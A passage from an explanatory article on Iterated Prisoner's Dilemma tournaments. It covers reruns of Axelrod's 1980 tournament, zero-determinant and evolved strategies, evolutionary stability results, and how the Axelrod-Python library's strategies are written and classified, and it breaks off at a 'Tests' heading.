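Champion cooperates for ten rounds and plays Tit For Tat for the next fifteen. From round 26 on, it defects only if the opponent defected in the previous round, has cooperated in less than 60 per cent of rounds, and has a cooperation rate lower than a random number between 0 and 1. To calculate that rate, the program counts the opponent's cooperative moves in a variable called ICOOP. The surviving code never sets ICOOP to zero at the start of a match.

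The count works only if the computer keeps ICOOP from one round to the next, so Axelrod tells users of the file to switch on a compiler option that preserves every such variable between calls. The same option also preserves ICOOP from one match to the next. Suppose the count stands at 140 after the first round of a new match, nearly all of it left over from the last one, and the new opponent defects in every later round. In round 26 Champion divides 140 by 26 and gets a cooperation rate of more than 500 per cent. The rate stays at or above 60 per cent through round 233, and four of the five matches end long before that. After a few matches the leftover count would be so large that Champion would never defect after round 25, whatever the opponent did.

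The authors added a line that resets ICOOP in round 1 and used the corrected version in all their results. They can't tell whether the error affected the 1980 tournament. If Axelrod ran every match as a separate job, ICOOP would have started from zero each time.

Even if the error was active, it probably doesn't explain why Champion came second. A leftover count makes the program more forgiving, which tends to lose points against opponents that defect often, but Champion's published score is about 12 points a match higher than the corrected version's. Chance doesn't explain it either, because Champion overtook the new second- or third-placed program in only one of the 25,000 runs. A Python version written from Axelrod's description of the strategy also fell well down the ranking.

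The first suggested explanation is that the 1980 tournament used a different version of Champion's code. Others are that it had too few repetitions, or that the old and new compilers differ. Whichever is right, Champion's published second place is unreliable. The rerun slightly strengthens Tit For Tat's win, increasing its lead over the runner-up from 0.8 points a match to about 2.6.

### How Borufsen's program works

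Borufsen's entry, called k42r in the code, plays Tit For Tat with two added rules for ending cycles of retaliation and one for giving up on cooperation with an opponent. The rules are easiest to follow in the Python translation in Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*.

In its normal mode, the program cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. After three consecutive rounds of mutual defection, it cooperates once to test whether the opponent will do the same. If the two players have been taking turns defecting, it cooperates the next time it would have defected.

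The second rule lets Borufsen's program return to cooperation after an accidental defection against Tit For Tat. Suppose both are cooperating when a move by Borufsen's program flips to defection. Tit For Tat defects in the next round, Borufsen's program in the one after that, and Tit For Tat again in the fourth. By then the alternation has occurred three times, so Borufsen's program cooperates where Tit For Tat would have defected, and both players are cooperating again. Over those four rounds, each player scores 2 points fewer than it would have under mutual cooperation. Two Tit For Tat players would have kept alternating until another accident.

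In round 27 and every 25 rounds after that, the program reviews the opponent's last 25 responses. It switches to constant defection, at least until the next review, in either of these cases:

- The opponent cooperated fewer than three times.
- The opponent cooperated between 8 and 17 times, and less than 70 per cent of those moves came after the program itself had cooperated.

The second condition tests whether the opponent responds to how it is treated. Tit For Tat passes because, after the first round, it cooperates only in reply to cooperation. Random usually fails because it cooperates in about half the rounds, and roughly half of those follow a defection. Against Random, constant defection earns an average of 3 points a round, while Tit For Tat earns only 2.25.

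Few opponents in the 1980 field made these mechanisms necessary. Knight and colleagues take Borufsen's third place as a sign that the mechanisms gave no great advantage in such a cooperative field.

### Adding one to four newcomers

Axelrod tested the robustness of his result by giving more weight to programs he already had. Knight and colleagues could add new ones, because the library contains 209 strategies that were not in the 1980 tournament. They had all 272 programs play one another, with 250 repetitions at each match length. They used the results to work out which program would have won if Axelrod had received any one, two, three or four of the new programs as extra entries, a total of 78,760,605 possible tournaments.

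| Newcomers | Possible tournaments | Tit For Tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

The first row's 84.7 per cent and Tit For Tat's 63 per cent measure different things, although the paper describes the first as an improvement on the second. The 63 per cent is the share of single runs that Tit For Tat won, and luck plays a part in single runs. The 84.7 per cent matches a whole number of fields, 177 out of 209, so each enlarged field seems to have had just one winner, based on scores averaged over the repetitions. Tit For Tat always wins the original field on averaged scores, so the natural baseline is 100 per cent. Adding a single newcomer unseated Tit For Tat in 32 of the 209 cases.

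One extra opponent can reverse the order because Tit For Tat's lead is small. Its average is 0.017 points a round higher than that of Borufsen's program, which adds up to about 1.1 points over 63 opponents. The order reverses if Borufsen's program scores over 1.1 points a round more than Tit For Tat does against the extra opponent.

The recovery with four newcomers is odd. Each newcomer shifts the difference between the two programs by a fixed amount, so one would expect Tit For Tat's share to keep falling, or at least to change gradually. Knight and colleagues point out the uneven pattern but don't explain it, and it may come from the calculation.

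They conclude that Tit For Tat is hard to displace from first place while the original entries make up most of the field. The four newcomers are only 6 per cent of the 67 programs, so this is a fairly mild test. Knight goes further and says the result shows weakness, because the field happened to suit Tit For Tat unusually well.

### Noise and larger fields

The other experiments changed the conditions more drastically. In the first, every move had a 1 per cent chance of flipping. The original field's average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and several programs from the middle of the ranking moved to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of Tit For Tat. The new winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, a little below the average, while Tit For Tat cooperated in 70 per cent.

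Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair to the original entrants. Axelrod's rules did not include noise, and many entrants would probably have built in some error correction if they had expected it. The experiment still shows which of the old programs cope with noise.

The next experiment added the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, which was built around zero-determinant strategies. These strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described the same year, can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' scores. Some are extortionate and others are generous. A generous one, ZD-GTFT-2, won the combined tournament with 2.834 points a round. Borufsen's program came second with 2.825, followed by Generous Tit For Tat with 2.819 and Tit For Tat with 2.812. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking,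 and cooperation stayed high at 0.73.

The largest tournament put all 272 programs together. The table shows how the two leading programs from the rerun did as the conditions changed.

| Field | Winner | Tit For Tat | Borufsen's program | Average cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 63 | Tit For Tat | 1st | 2nd | 0.75 |
| Original 63, 1% noise | Another original entry | below 10th | 10th | 0.65 |
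| Original 63 plus Stewart and Plotkin's | ZD-GTFT-2 | 4th | 2nd | 0.73 |
| All 272 | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | below 16th | 16th | 0.63 |

Borufsen's program scored highest of the original entries in the field of 272, with 2.735 points a round to the winner's 2.802. Eleven of the fifteen programs ahead of it were trained automatically, either by evolutionary algorithms or by a similar search method called particle swarm optimisation. They were trained on strategies from the same library, so they had already played many of their opponents here. People wrote the other four, including Omega TFT, a Tit For Tat variant that came third.

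The leading programs cooperate strongly with one another but not with lower-ranked opponents, which they seem to exploit. Tit For Tat can't exploit opponents this way, since it never defects more often than they do. The authors find that the new leaders don't necessarily follow Axelrod's advice. The leaders fit different advice from earlier work by some of the authors, which holds that it pays to be a little envious and to adjust to how cooperative the field is, and that there is nothing wrong with being clever.

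The old programs did better in the large field once there was noise. The best original entry came fifth with 1 per cent noise and third with 5 per cent, so some of the 1980 programs can compete with much newer ones. The authors suggest that these programs were too elaborate for a stable, cooperative field, and that their extra complexity helps when moves go wrong or opponents are harder to deal with.

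The paper confirms that Tit For Tat leads the original field and supports Axelrod's view that reciprocity, with retaliation and forgiveness, can sustain cooperation. But it rejects the common belief that Tit For Tat is the best strategy in general, and Knight writes in the blog post that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake."

He applies the same caution to the tournament of 272. A three-round game has 2²¹ possible strategies, and the same method of counting gives about 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ for a 200-round match. Any tournament can include only a tiny fraction of them, limited to those that somebody thought to write down or train.

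## Why the winner depends on who else takes part

A tournament score is an average over opponents. Let *V*ᵢⱼ be what strategy *i* scores against strategy *j*, and let *p*ⱼ be the share of the field that plays *j*. Strategy *i* then scores

*s*ᵢ = *p*₁*V*ᵢ₁ + *p*₂*V*ᵢ₂ + … + *p*ₙ*V*ᵢₙ.

Axelrod's evolutionary simulation uses the same formula, but the shares change from one generation to the next. In a single round robin, the list of entrants fixes them. Changing the shares can change the ranking even though the pairwise scores, which depend only on the two strategies and the rules of the match, stay the same.

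Three strategies are enough to show that the winner depends on who else takes part. The table gives scores for 200-round matches without noise, including each strategy's match against a copy of itself.

| Strategy | vs Always Cooperate | vs Tit For Tat | vs Always Defect | Total, field of three | vs Grim | Total, field of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 |
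| Tit For Tat | 600 | 600 | 199 | 1,399 | 600 | 1,999 |
| Always Defect | 1,000 | 204 | 200 | 1,404 | 204 | 1,608 |
| Grim | 600 | 600 | 199 | not entered | 600 | 1,999 |

Always Defect wins the field of three by five points at any match length. When Grim enters, Tit For Tat and Grim tie for first and Always Defect finishes almost 400 points behind them, even though no strategy has changed its behaviour.

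Suppose the field has *c* entrants that always cooperate, *r* that retaliate as Tit For Tat and Grim do, and *d* that always defect. Tit For Tat's total then exceeds Always Defect's by 396*r* − 400*c* − *d*. In a field like this, which of them scores higher depends on whether there are more retaliators than unconditional cooperators. Adding a second copy of Always Cooperate to the field of four puts Always Defect back in front, by 2,608 to 2,599, even though the copy adds no new behaviour. Some ranking methods try to cancel out such duplicates. Real fields can be just as sensitive. When one extra program joined the 1980 field in the modern rerun, Tit For Tat lost first place in 32 of 209 cases.

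### Format, success and payoffs

The field isn't the only choice an organiser makes. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, went back to the printed scores of Axelrod's first tournament and varied his other choices. (Amnon Rapoport had been an entrant himself, and his program with William Stein came sixth.)

"Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?" first changes the format of Axelrod's original tournament. It divides the fifteen programs into three groups of five, holds a round robin in each group, and sends the three winners to a final round robin. It does this for all 756,756 ways of filling the groups.

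| Program | Reached the final | Won the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Tit For Tat | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

Tit For Tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of its finals. The margins in these finals are tiny. The entries by Tideman and Chieruzzi and by Stein and Rapoport defect in the last two rounds, so they score 600 points to a nice opponent's 595. In a final with Tit For Tat and Nydegger's program, Stein and Rapoport's program scores 1,796 and the other two score 1,795 each. If the game's length were unknown, as in Axelrod's second tournament, most finals between nice programs would be ties.

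A round robin among the eight nice programs alone also has a different winner, Stein and Rapoport's entry. Rapoport and colleagues put Tit For Tat joint last, but in their own table of scores it ties with four others for third place. Five points separate the first program from the last.

They then ranked the programs by matches won, as most sports leagues do. Tit For Tat comes last, since it can't win a match. In their table, Joss won the most matches, 12, though it was twelfth on points. (Their text instead names Feld's program, which won 10.) The rank correlation between points and matches won is −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Axelrod's reply to Behr, that ranking this way changes the game, applies here too.

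A better objection is that a strategy's score depends on all the opponents in the field, while a player may only want to know how to deal with one partner. In the first tournament, those opponents included Downing's and Graaskamp's programs. Rapoport and colleagues add that Axelrod never explained what he meant by playing "effectively".

The payoffs matter as well. Any numbers that satisfy the two conditions make a prisoner's dilemma, and Axelrod used only one set. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah tested seven sets in experiments with people, and cooperation ranged from 27 to 77 per cent. The lowest rate came from a game that paid 50 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 each for mutual cooperation, −1 each for mutual defection and −50 for cooperating with a defector. Rapoport and colleagues guess that Tit For Tat might not win a tournament with still more extreme payoffs, but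 they didn't run one.

The small example suggests that they are right, at least where some entrants cooperate unconditionally. With payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, Always Defect collects 10,000 points from Always Cooperate in 200 rounds, while Tit For Tat collects 200. Against a retaliator, Always Defect gets −149 and Tit For Tat gets 200. In a field with one Always Cooperate and one Always Defect, it takes 29 retaliators to put Tit For Tat ahead of Always Defect, compared with two under Axelrod's payoffs.

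### No strategy resists every newcomer

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once nearly the whole population plays it, selection removes any small group that plays something else. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no strategy without random moves has this property when the game is likely to last long enough. For each such strategy, there is some small group of rivals that selection would not remove.

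When two copies of such a strategy meet, only one sequence of moves can occur, so the strategy's instructions for all other histories are never used. A newcomer can therefore copy the resident strategy on that one sequence and differ from it everywhere else. It scores exactly as much as the residents do, so selection favors neither. Now suppose that mutation keeps producing a few players of a third strategy, which departs from the usual sequence and rewards the newcomer's response to this departure more than the residents' response. The newcomer now does better than the residents and spreads. One can construct such a newcomer and third strategy for any resident strategy.

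For Tit For Tat the pair can be Tit For Two Tats and Suspicious Tit For Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. These are the expected totals when the game continues with probability 0.9 after each round:

| Strategy | vs Tit For Tat | vs Tit For Two Tats | vs Suspicious Tit For Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit For Tat | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| Tit For Two Tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
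| Suspicious Tit For Tat | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

Suspicious Tit For Tat does badly among Tit For Tat players and stays rare. While a few remain, Tit For Two Tats does better than Tit For Tat because it ignores Suspicious Tit For Tat's opening defection, whereas Tit For Tat retaliates and the two then take turns defecting. As Tit For Two Tats becomes common, Suspicious Tit For Tat also begins to profit.

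García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how Always Defect can invade a population of Tit For Tat players even if no third strategy is present at the start. Always Defect can't invade directly. But if Always Cooperate appears, it scores the same as Tit For Tat, so its numbers drift up and down by chance. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the residents get 30 points each. Always Defect gets 50 against Always Cooperate and 14 against Tit For Tat, so it averages more than 30 and can invade once Always Cooperate exceeds 4/9 of the population.

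Cooperation can return in a similar way. Among players who always defect, Suspicious Tit For Tat also defects in every round, so its share of the population can grow by random drift. A third strategy may then enter, one that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent's previous move. Against Always Defect it scores 8.1, less than the 10 that the residents get. Against Suspicious Tit For Tat it establishes mutual cooperation and scores 27. It spreads once Suspicious Tit For Tat makes up just over 10 per cent of the population.

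García and van Veelen had already proved that every equilibrium of the repeated game has some such way out. Here they checked it by simulation, with populations of 512 and 1,024 players. Each player was a finite-state automaton, a machine that makes a fixed move in each of its states and changes state according to the opponent's move. Players met in random pairs and reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and one in 10,000 mutated by gaining, losing or altering a state. The average payoff repeatedly rose and fell as cooperation took hold and collapsed. They conclude that the supply of newcomers influences the level of cooperation more than the sophistication of the players does.

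These results do not contradict the claim that Tit For Tat is in equilibrium with itself when the continuation probability is at least 2/3. No single newcomer does better than the residents, but a combination of newcomers can. The proofs also don't show how long a cooperative population lasts before cooperation breaks down.

Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that the original theorem doesn't apply if players always have some chance of making a wrong move. Every history then occurs sooner or later, so a newcomer can no longer differ from the residents without affecting its score. Under these conditions, a strategy can be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Always Defect meets this requirement because defecting is the better move against it whatever has happened before. Tit For Tat doesn't, because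 when two Tit For Tat players meet, either would do better by forgiving an accidental defection.

### Noise and the 1991 tournament

Mistakes can also change the ranking even when the entrants stay the same. Suppose Tit For Tat, Generous Tit For Tat with a forgiveness rate of 1/3, and Always Defect play long matches. Without noise, Tit For Tat averages 3 points a round against itself, 3 against Generous Tit For Tat and 1 against Always Defect, a total of 7. Generous Tit For Tat gets 3, 3 and 0.67 against the same opponents, a total of 6.67. If moves occasionally flip, two Tit For Tat players average only 2.25 against each other, and Tit For Tat's total falls to 6.25. Generous Tit For Tat stays very close to 6.67 and takes first place, because its forgiveness quickly ends each run of retaliation.

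Tit For Tat did not win the tournament with noise that Bendor, Kramer and Stout ran in 1991. Their paper introduced a strategy called Nice and Forgiving, one of several from those years that cope better with mistakes. Rapoport and colleagues list two other studies in which Tit For Tat did not win, by Donninger in 1986 and by Nowak and Sigmund in 1993.

### What Axelrod claimed

Axelrod's first article already says that a strategy's success depends on the strategies it meets, and he used his second tournament, reweighted fields and evolutionary simulation to test how much. He claimed that Tit For Tat was robust, meaning that it does well in many different fields, which he attributed partly to its being nice. A broad field in which Tit For Tat does badly would refute this claim, but finding a field with a different winner does not.

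Part of the claim holds up well, even in critics' own tests. The eight nice programs took 99.7 per cent of the wins in the two-stage tournaments of Rapoport and colleagues. The claim about Tit For Tat holds only in a weaker form. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024), Tit For Tat came 69th in a tournament of 204 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library, ahead of two thirds of the field. It scored 2.638 points a round, and the winner scored 2.944. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Harper and colleagues, 2017), Tit For Tat never won in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament of 176 strategies.

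Tit For Tat is a safe choice for someone who knows nothing about the other players, but far from the best one. Axelrod's weakest claim is in the first sentence of his first article, which calls the article a "primer" on playing the game effectively. Many later writers accepted that description and repeated the article's advice without Axelrod's conditions.

### Zero-determinant strategies and the 2012 tournament

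Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how a player in the repeated game can dictate a relation between the two scores, which nobody had noticed for three decades. In an online exchange about the paper, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), the physicist and computer scientist William Press says that he had been searching by computer for stable strategies and his program kept crashing. He had written it on the assumption that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which is false for some strategies. Press took the problem to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general solution a day later.

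Their proof uses determinants, which is where the name "zero-determinant" comes from, but a simpler argument gives the same result. Let player X use a memory-one strategy that cooperates with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ after the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's own move first. Let *v*₁ to *v*₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each outcome over a long match. X cooperates in CC and CD, so X's cooperation rate is *v*₁ + *v*₂. But each outcome also sets the chance that X cooperates in the next round, so the same rate equals *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

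(*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0,

whatever the opponent does.

The players' average scores are weighted sums of the same four shares. X gets 3*v*₁ + 0*v*₂ + 5*v*₃ + 1*v*₄, and the opponent, Y, gets 3*v*₁ + 5*v*₂ + 0*v*₃ + 1*v*₄. X can therefore choose the four probabilities so that the equation becomes an equation in the scores.

Extort-2 cooperates with probabilities 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. The four coefficients in the equation are then −1/9, −1/2, 1/3 and 0, or −2, −9, 6 and 0 after multiplying by 18. In each outcome, that number equals X's payoff minus 1, less twice Y's payoff minus 1. After CD, for example, it is (0 − 1) − 2(5 − 1) = −9. The equation therefore says that

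*s*_X − 1 = 2(*s*_Y − 1).

X's gain over mutual defection is always twice Y's. Y does best by cooperating in every round, in which case X averages 3.5 points and Y 2.25. Press and Dyson call this extortion. They also simulated a factor of five, with Y changing its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. In all ten runs they plot, Y ended up cooperating fully, with 1.59 points to X's 3.94. Y's only alternative is to refuse, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that X relents.

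Tit For Tat belongs to the same family. Its coefficients are 0, −1, 1 and 0, which are X's payoffs minus Y's, divided by five, so it forces the two scores to be equal. Generous members of the family take the larger share of any loss relative to the cooperative score of 3. For example, ZDGTFT-2, with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4, enforces *s*_X − 3 = 2(*s*_Y − 3), so if Y scores half a point below 3, X scores a full point below it.

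Extortionists do badly against one another. Two Extort-2 players must each satisfy *s* − 1 = 2(*s* − 1), which only 1 satisfies, so they are stuck with the score for mutual defection. Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament of 19 strategies included both extortionate and generous members of the family. Axelrod-Python lists the places:

| Strategy | Place by average score | Place by matches won |
|---|---|---|
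| ZDGTFT-2 | 1 | 16 |
| Generous Tit For Tat | 2 | 18 |
| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | 7 | 13 |
| Random | 8 | 8 |
| Grim | 10 | 11 |
| Extort-2 | 18 | 2 |

Random finished two places above Grim, although Random had been last or next to last in both of Axelrod's tournaments. This is weak evidence about Random, because the library's maintainers warn that the details of the tournament are unclear from Stewart and Plotkin's article and that they had to guess how several of the 19 strategies worked.

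But the result for extortion has held up in larger fields. Extort-2 came 200th of the 204 strategies in Knight and colleagues' tournament, even though it won 85 per cent of its matches. It spent 65 per cent of its rounds in mutual defection. ZDGTFT-2 came 31st without winning a match. The leading strategies cooperated with one another and extorted only the weak ones, which a fixed four-probability rule can't do. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin also found that generous strategies replace extortionate ones in large evolving populations.

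### The team from Southampton

A 2004 tournament marking the anniversary of Axelrod's let people submit several programs, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60. The field had 233 entries according to Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, and 223 according to Rapoport and colleagues. Glynatsi and Knight report that the Southampton programs could recognise one another and then worked together to raise the score of a chosen few, and that three of them took the top places.

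A group of programs can greatly raise the scores of a few of its members. Suppose that 57 programs in a group of 60 always cooperated with the other three, which always defected against them. Each of the three would get 5 points a round from those 57 opponents instead of the 3 points for mutual cooperation, which would add about half a point a round to its average over 233 entries. By comparison, Tit For Tat won the second tournament in 1980 by less than 0.01 points a round.

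The Southampton programs used only the moves of the match, which every strategy may use, so they do not seem to have broken any rule of the game, although some commentators objected that the prisoners in the story cannot communicate. The programs did change the field, and the same trick does not help without partners in it. The library's Handshake strategy opens with one cooperation and one defection, then cooperates for the rest of the match with any opponent that does the same and defects against everyone else. It came last among the 204 strategies of Knight and colleagues.

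In the 2004 results, Rapoport and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.45 between points and matches won, so strategies that won more matches tended to score fewer points overall.

### 195 strategies in random fields

Because a tournament's result depends on who enters, one remedy is to run tournaments with thousands of different sets of entrants. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) took 195 strategies from the library and drew 11,400 random subsets of 3 to 195 strategies. For each subset they also drew a match length of up to 200 rounds, a noise level, a probability that a match would end after each round, and a number of repetitions between 10 and 100. They then ran four tournaments per subset: one with fixed length and no noise, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both noise and a random ending. This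 made about 45,600 tournaments, in which strategies did not play copies of themselves.

Dividing each strategy's place, counted from zero, by the number of its rivals makes results from fields of different sizes comparable. The winner gets 0 and the last strategy gets 1. The table shows the strategies with the lowest median value.

| Type of tournament | Number analysed | First | Second | Third |
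|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | about 11,400 | Evolved HMM 5 (0.007) | Evolved FSM 16 (0.010) | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (0.011) |
| Noise of at most 10% | 1,150 | DBS (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.008) | Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (0.013) |
| Random ending, at most 10% a round | 1,134 | Evolved FSM 16 (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.013) | MEM2 (0.027) |
| Noise and random ending | 117 | Raider (0.022) | MEM2 (0.037) | Prober 3 (0.039) |

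The strategies with "Evolved" in their names were trained against the library, as were most of the leaders in the field of 272. DBS, a strategy from 2006, tries to tell whether an opponent's defection was accidental or deliberate. Glynatsi and colleagues say it won every noisy tournament it entered, but its median rank of 0, meaning first place, shows only that it won at least half of them.

Prober 3 defects in the first round and cooperates in the second, then defects forever if the opponent also cooperated in the second. It finished 17th of 19 in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, but it comes third here when moves are noisy and matches can be short. BackStabber and DoubleCrosser, which use the match length to defect in the last two rounds, are in the top fifteen only when the length is fixed. Tit For Tat is not in the top fifteen for any type of tournament.

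Glynatsi and colleagues stress that no strategy does well everywhere, though Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 comes close. This finite state machine, which has sixteen states and was trained with 5 per cent noise, ranks fourth, second, second and fourth in the four tournament types, and is the only strategy in the top fifteen of all four. They connect this result to a familiar lesson from machine learning, that training with noise makes a system more adaptable.

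From the winners and from correlations across all the tournaments, they draw five pieces of advice. The evidence for them varies.

Nice strategies tend to do well when there is no noise or the matches are long. How often a strategy cooperates after mutual cooperation has a correlation of 0.50 with finishing high in standard tournaments and 0.21 in noisy ones, but almost no correlation when matches are noisy and end at random.

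There is good evidence for retaliating quickly in short matches, but less for being generous in noisy ones. Forgiving a defection correlates with a worse place in all four types of tournament, and more strongly when matches end at random. The correlation is also somewhat stronger in noisy tournaments than in standard ones (0.34 against 0.23). The case for generosity in noisy matches comes mainly from the winners, which cooperate about half the time after an opponent defects on them.

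It helps to be a little envious. Strategies tended to do better the more they behaved like zero-determinant strategies, though no zero-determinant strategy was among the top performers. Glynatsi and colleagues suspect that the winners exploit weak opponents and cooperate with strong ones, but they can't confirm this because they kept only summaries of each tournament, not the individual matches.

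Be clever. This reverses Axelrod's advice most directly, and the trained strategies and DBS bear it out.

In most types of tournament, the typical winner cooperated about as often as the average entrant. This might explain Tit For Tat's early success, because copying the opponent brings its cooperation rate close to the field's. The advice to adapt to the environment is hard to follow, though, because a strategy's cooperation rate depends on its opponents as well as its own rules, and no entrant knows the field's average beforehand.

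Results averaged over thousands of random fields still depend on how the strategies are weighted. Each of the 195 strategies was equally likely to enter, so over many draws the average field matches the full library, with every strategy weighted equally. The library includes families of similar strategies, such as the Meta strategies, which combine the moves of a team of other strategies, and a family with ten members counts ten times as much as a single strategy.

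The organisers' settings matter just as much. In an earlier version of the same study, Glynatsi and Knight ranked the noisy tournaments with noise levels drawn from between 0 and 1. At a noise level of 0.5 every strategy plays at random, and at 1 each does the opposite of what its author intended. The three rankings below come from the same collection of tournaments.

| Noise levels included | First | Second | Third |
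|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Grumpy (0.140) | e (0.194) | Tit For 2 Tats (0.206) |
| Below 0.5 | MEM2 (0.061) | Spiteful Tit For Tat (0.063) | Nice Meta Winner (0.066) |
| At most 0.1 | DBS (0) | Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (0.008) | Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (0.013) |

The leaders in the first row ranked high because of tournaments with noise above 0.5, and they did poorly when noise was lower. No strategy is in the top fifteen for both the first and third rows. Glynatsi and Knight noticed the problem and printed the second ranking beside the first, and the 2024 version uses only tournaments with noise of at most 0.1. The 2024 version reports that the general conclusions are the same for the full data. That may be true of the five properties, but it is plainly not true of which strategies rank highest.

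The random endings had the same flaw. The ending probability was drawn from 0 to 1, so half the tournaments had a continuation probability below 1/2, where even Grim's threat of permanent defection can't make cooperation worthwhile. Matches in those tournaments lasted less than two rounds on average. Always Defect came second over the full range of ending probabilities, but it falls out of the top fifteen when the ending probability is at most 0.1.

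## How the Axelrod-Python library is built

A study of thousands of tournaments with randomly chosen strategies needs hundreds of strategies that run in the same program. For most of the game's history, no such collection existed. Researchers published a strategy as a few sentences of prose or a fragment of code, and often tested it only against opponents they had picked themselves. In their 2016 paper on Axelrod-Python, Knight and colleagues complain that many descriptions are too vague to program from, and that some researchers revised a strategy without changing its name or the published code. Of the well-known tournaments, only Axelrod's second made the full source code of its strategies available, and that code had no proper tests and little documentation.

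### Earlier collections

Other collections besides the University of Michigan's Fortran archive preceded Axelrod-Python. A group at the University of Lille has studied the game by simulation since the 1990s. In *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mathieu and Delahaye (2017) ran up to 6,000 strategies at once on the group's software. Their website offers the strategies, the experiments and the simulator. CoopSim, by the philosopher Eckhart Arnold, is another simulator of the repeated game.

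One person or group maintained each of these collections, but Knight wanted contributions from anyone. In February 2015 he put a Python version of Axelrod's tournament online with a handful of strategies and asked readers for more in a blog post, *an iterated prisoners dilemma on github* (2015). Someone submitted a strategy before he had published the post.

### Writing and entering a strategy

Every strategy in the library builds on a Python class called `Player`, which records the player's moves. A contributor adds a name, a short description, a set of labels and a function that returns C or D. The example below implements the rule "cooperate until the opponent defects three times in a row, then defect for ever".

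```python
import axelrod as axl
C, D = axl.Action.C, axl.Action.D

class ThreeStrikes(axl.Player):
    """Cooperates until the opponent defects three
    times in a row, then always defects."""
    name = "Three Strikes"
    classifier = dict(
        stochastic=False,
        memory_depth=float("inf"),  # uses the whole history
        manipulates_state=False,
        manipulates_source=False,
        inspects_source=False,
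        long_run_time=False,
    )

    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.angry = False

    def strategy(self, opponent):
        if opponent.history[-3:] == [D, D, D]:
            self.angry = True
        return D if self.angry else C

players = [s() for s in axl.demo_strategies]
players.append(ThreeStrikes())
results = axl.Tournament(players, seed=1).play()
print(results.ranked_names)
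```

The last four lines enter the strategy in a tournament with the library's five demonstration strategies. Without the newcomer, Axelrod-Python gives the ranking as Defector (Always Defect), Grudger (Grim), Tit For Tat, Cooperator (Always Cooperate) and Random. With it, the expected scores per 200-round match are 519 for Grudger, 515 for Three Strikes, 490 for Tit For Tat and 444 for Defector, which drops from first to fourth. (The library leaves matches between copies out of its rankings.)

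A strategy in Axelrod-Python receives its opponent as a Python object and can read the opponent's whole history, whereas a Fortran function of 1980 received six numbers each round. Passing the object is convenient for contributors, but it also lets a strategy look at things no player should see, such as the opponent's code.

Players can also use information about the match, such as its length and payoffs. Axelrod-Python's *Writing the new strategy* gives the example of Stalker, whose "wish score" is halfway between R and P, or 2 points a round with the usual payoffs. Stalker recalculates this score if the organiser changes the payoffs.

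### Labels

The labels in the example make it possible to pick out strategies by type. They record how many past rounds a strategy uses, whether it makes random choices, whether it is slow to run and whether it breaks Axelrod's rules. A further label lists which facts about the match it uses. Axelrod-Python's *Classification of strategies* shows how to filter by them:

| Filter | Strategies |
|---|---|
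| Makes random choices | 88 |
| Uses exactly one past round | 33 |
| Uses one to four past rounds | 57 |
| Uses the match length | 22 |
| Slow to run | 19 |

A strategy's label can depend on its settings. Joss normally cooperates with probability 0.9 after the opponent cooperates, so the library labels it random. If that probability is set to 1, Joss becomes deterministic and its label changes.

Contributors fill in most strategy labels by hand and sometimes make mistakes. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of axelrod* include corrections to the labels of Grudger and Random. A function added in 2020 automatically checks what information each strategy uses.

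### Tests

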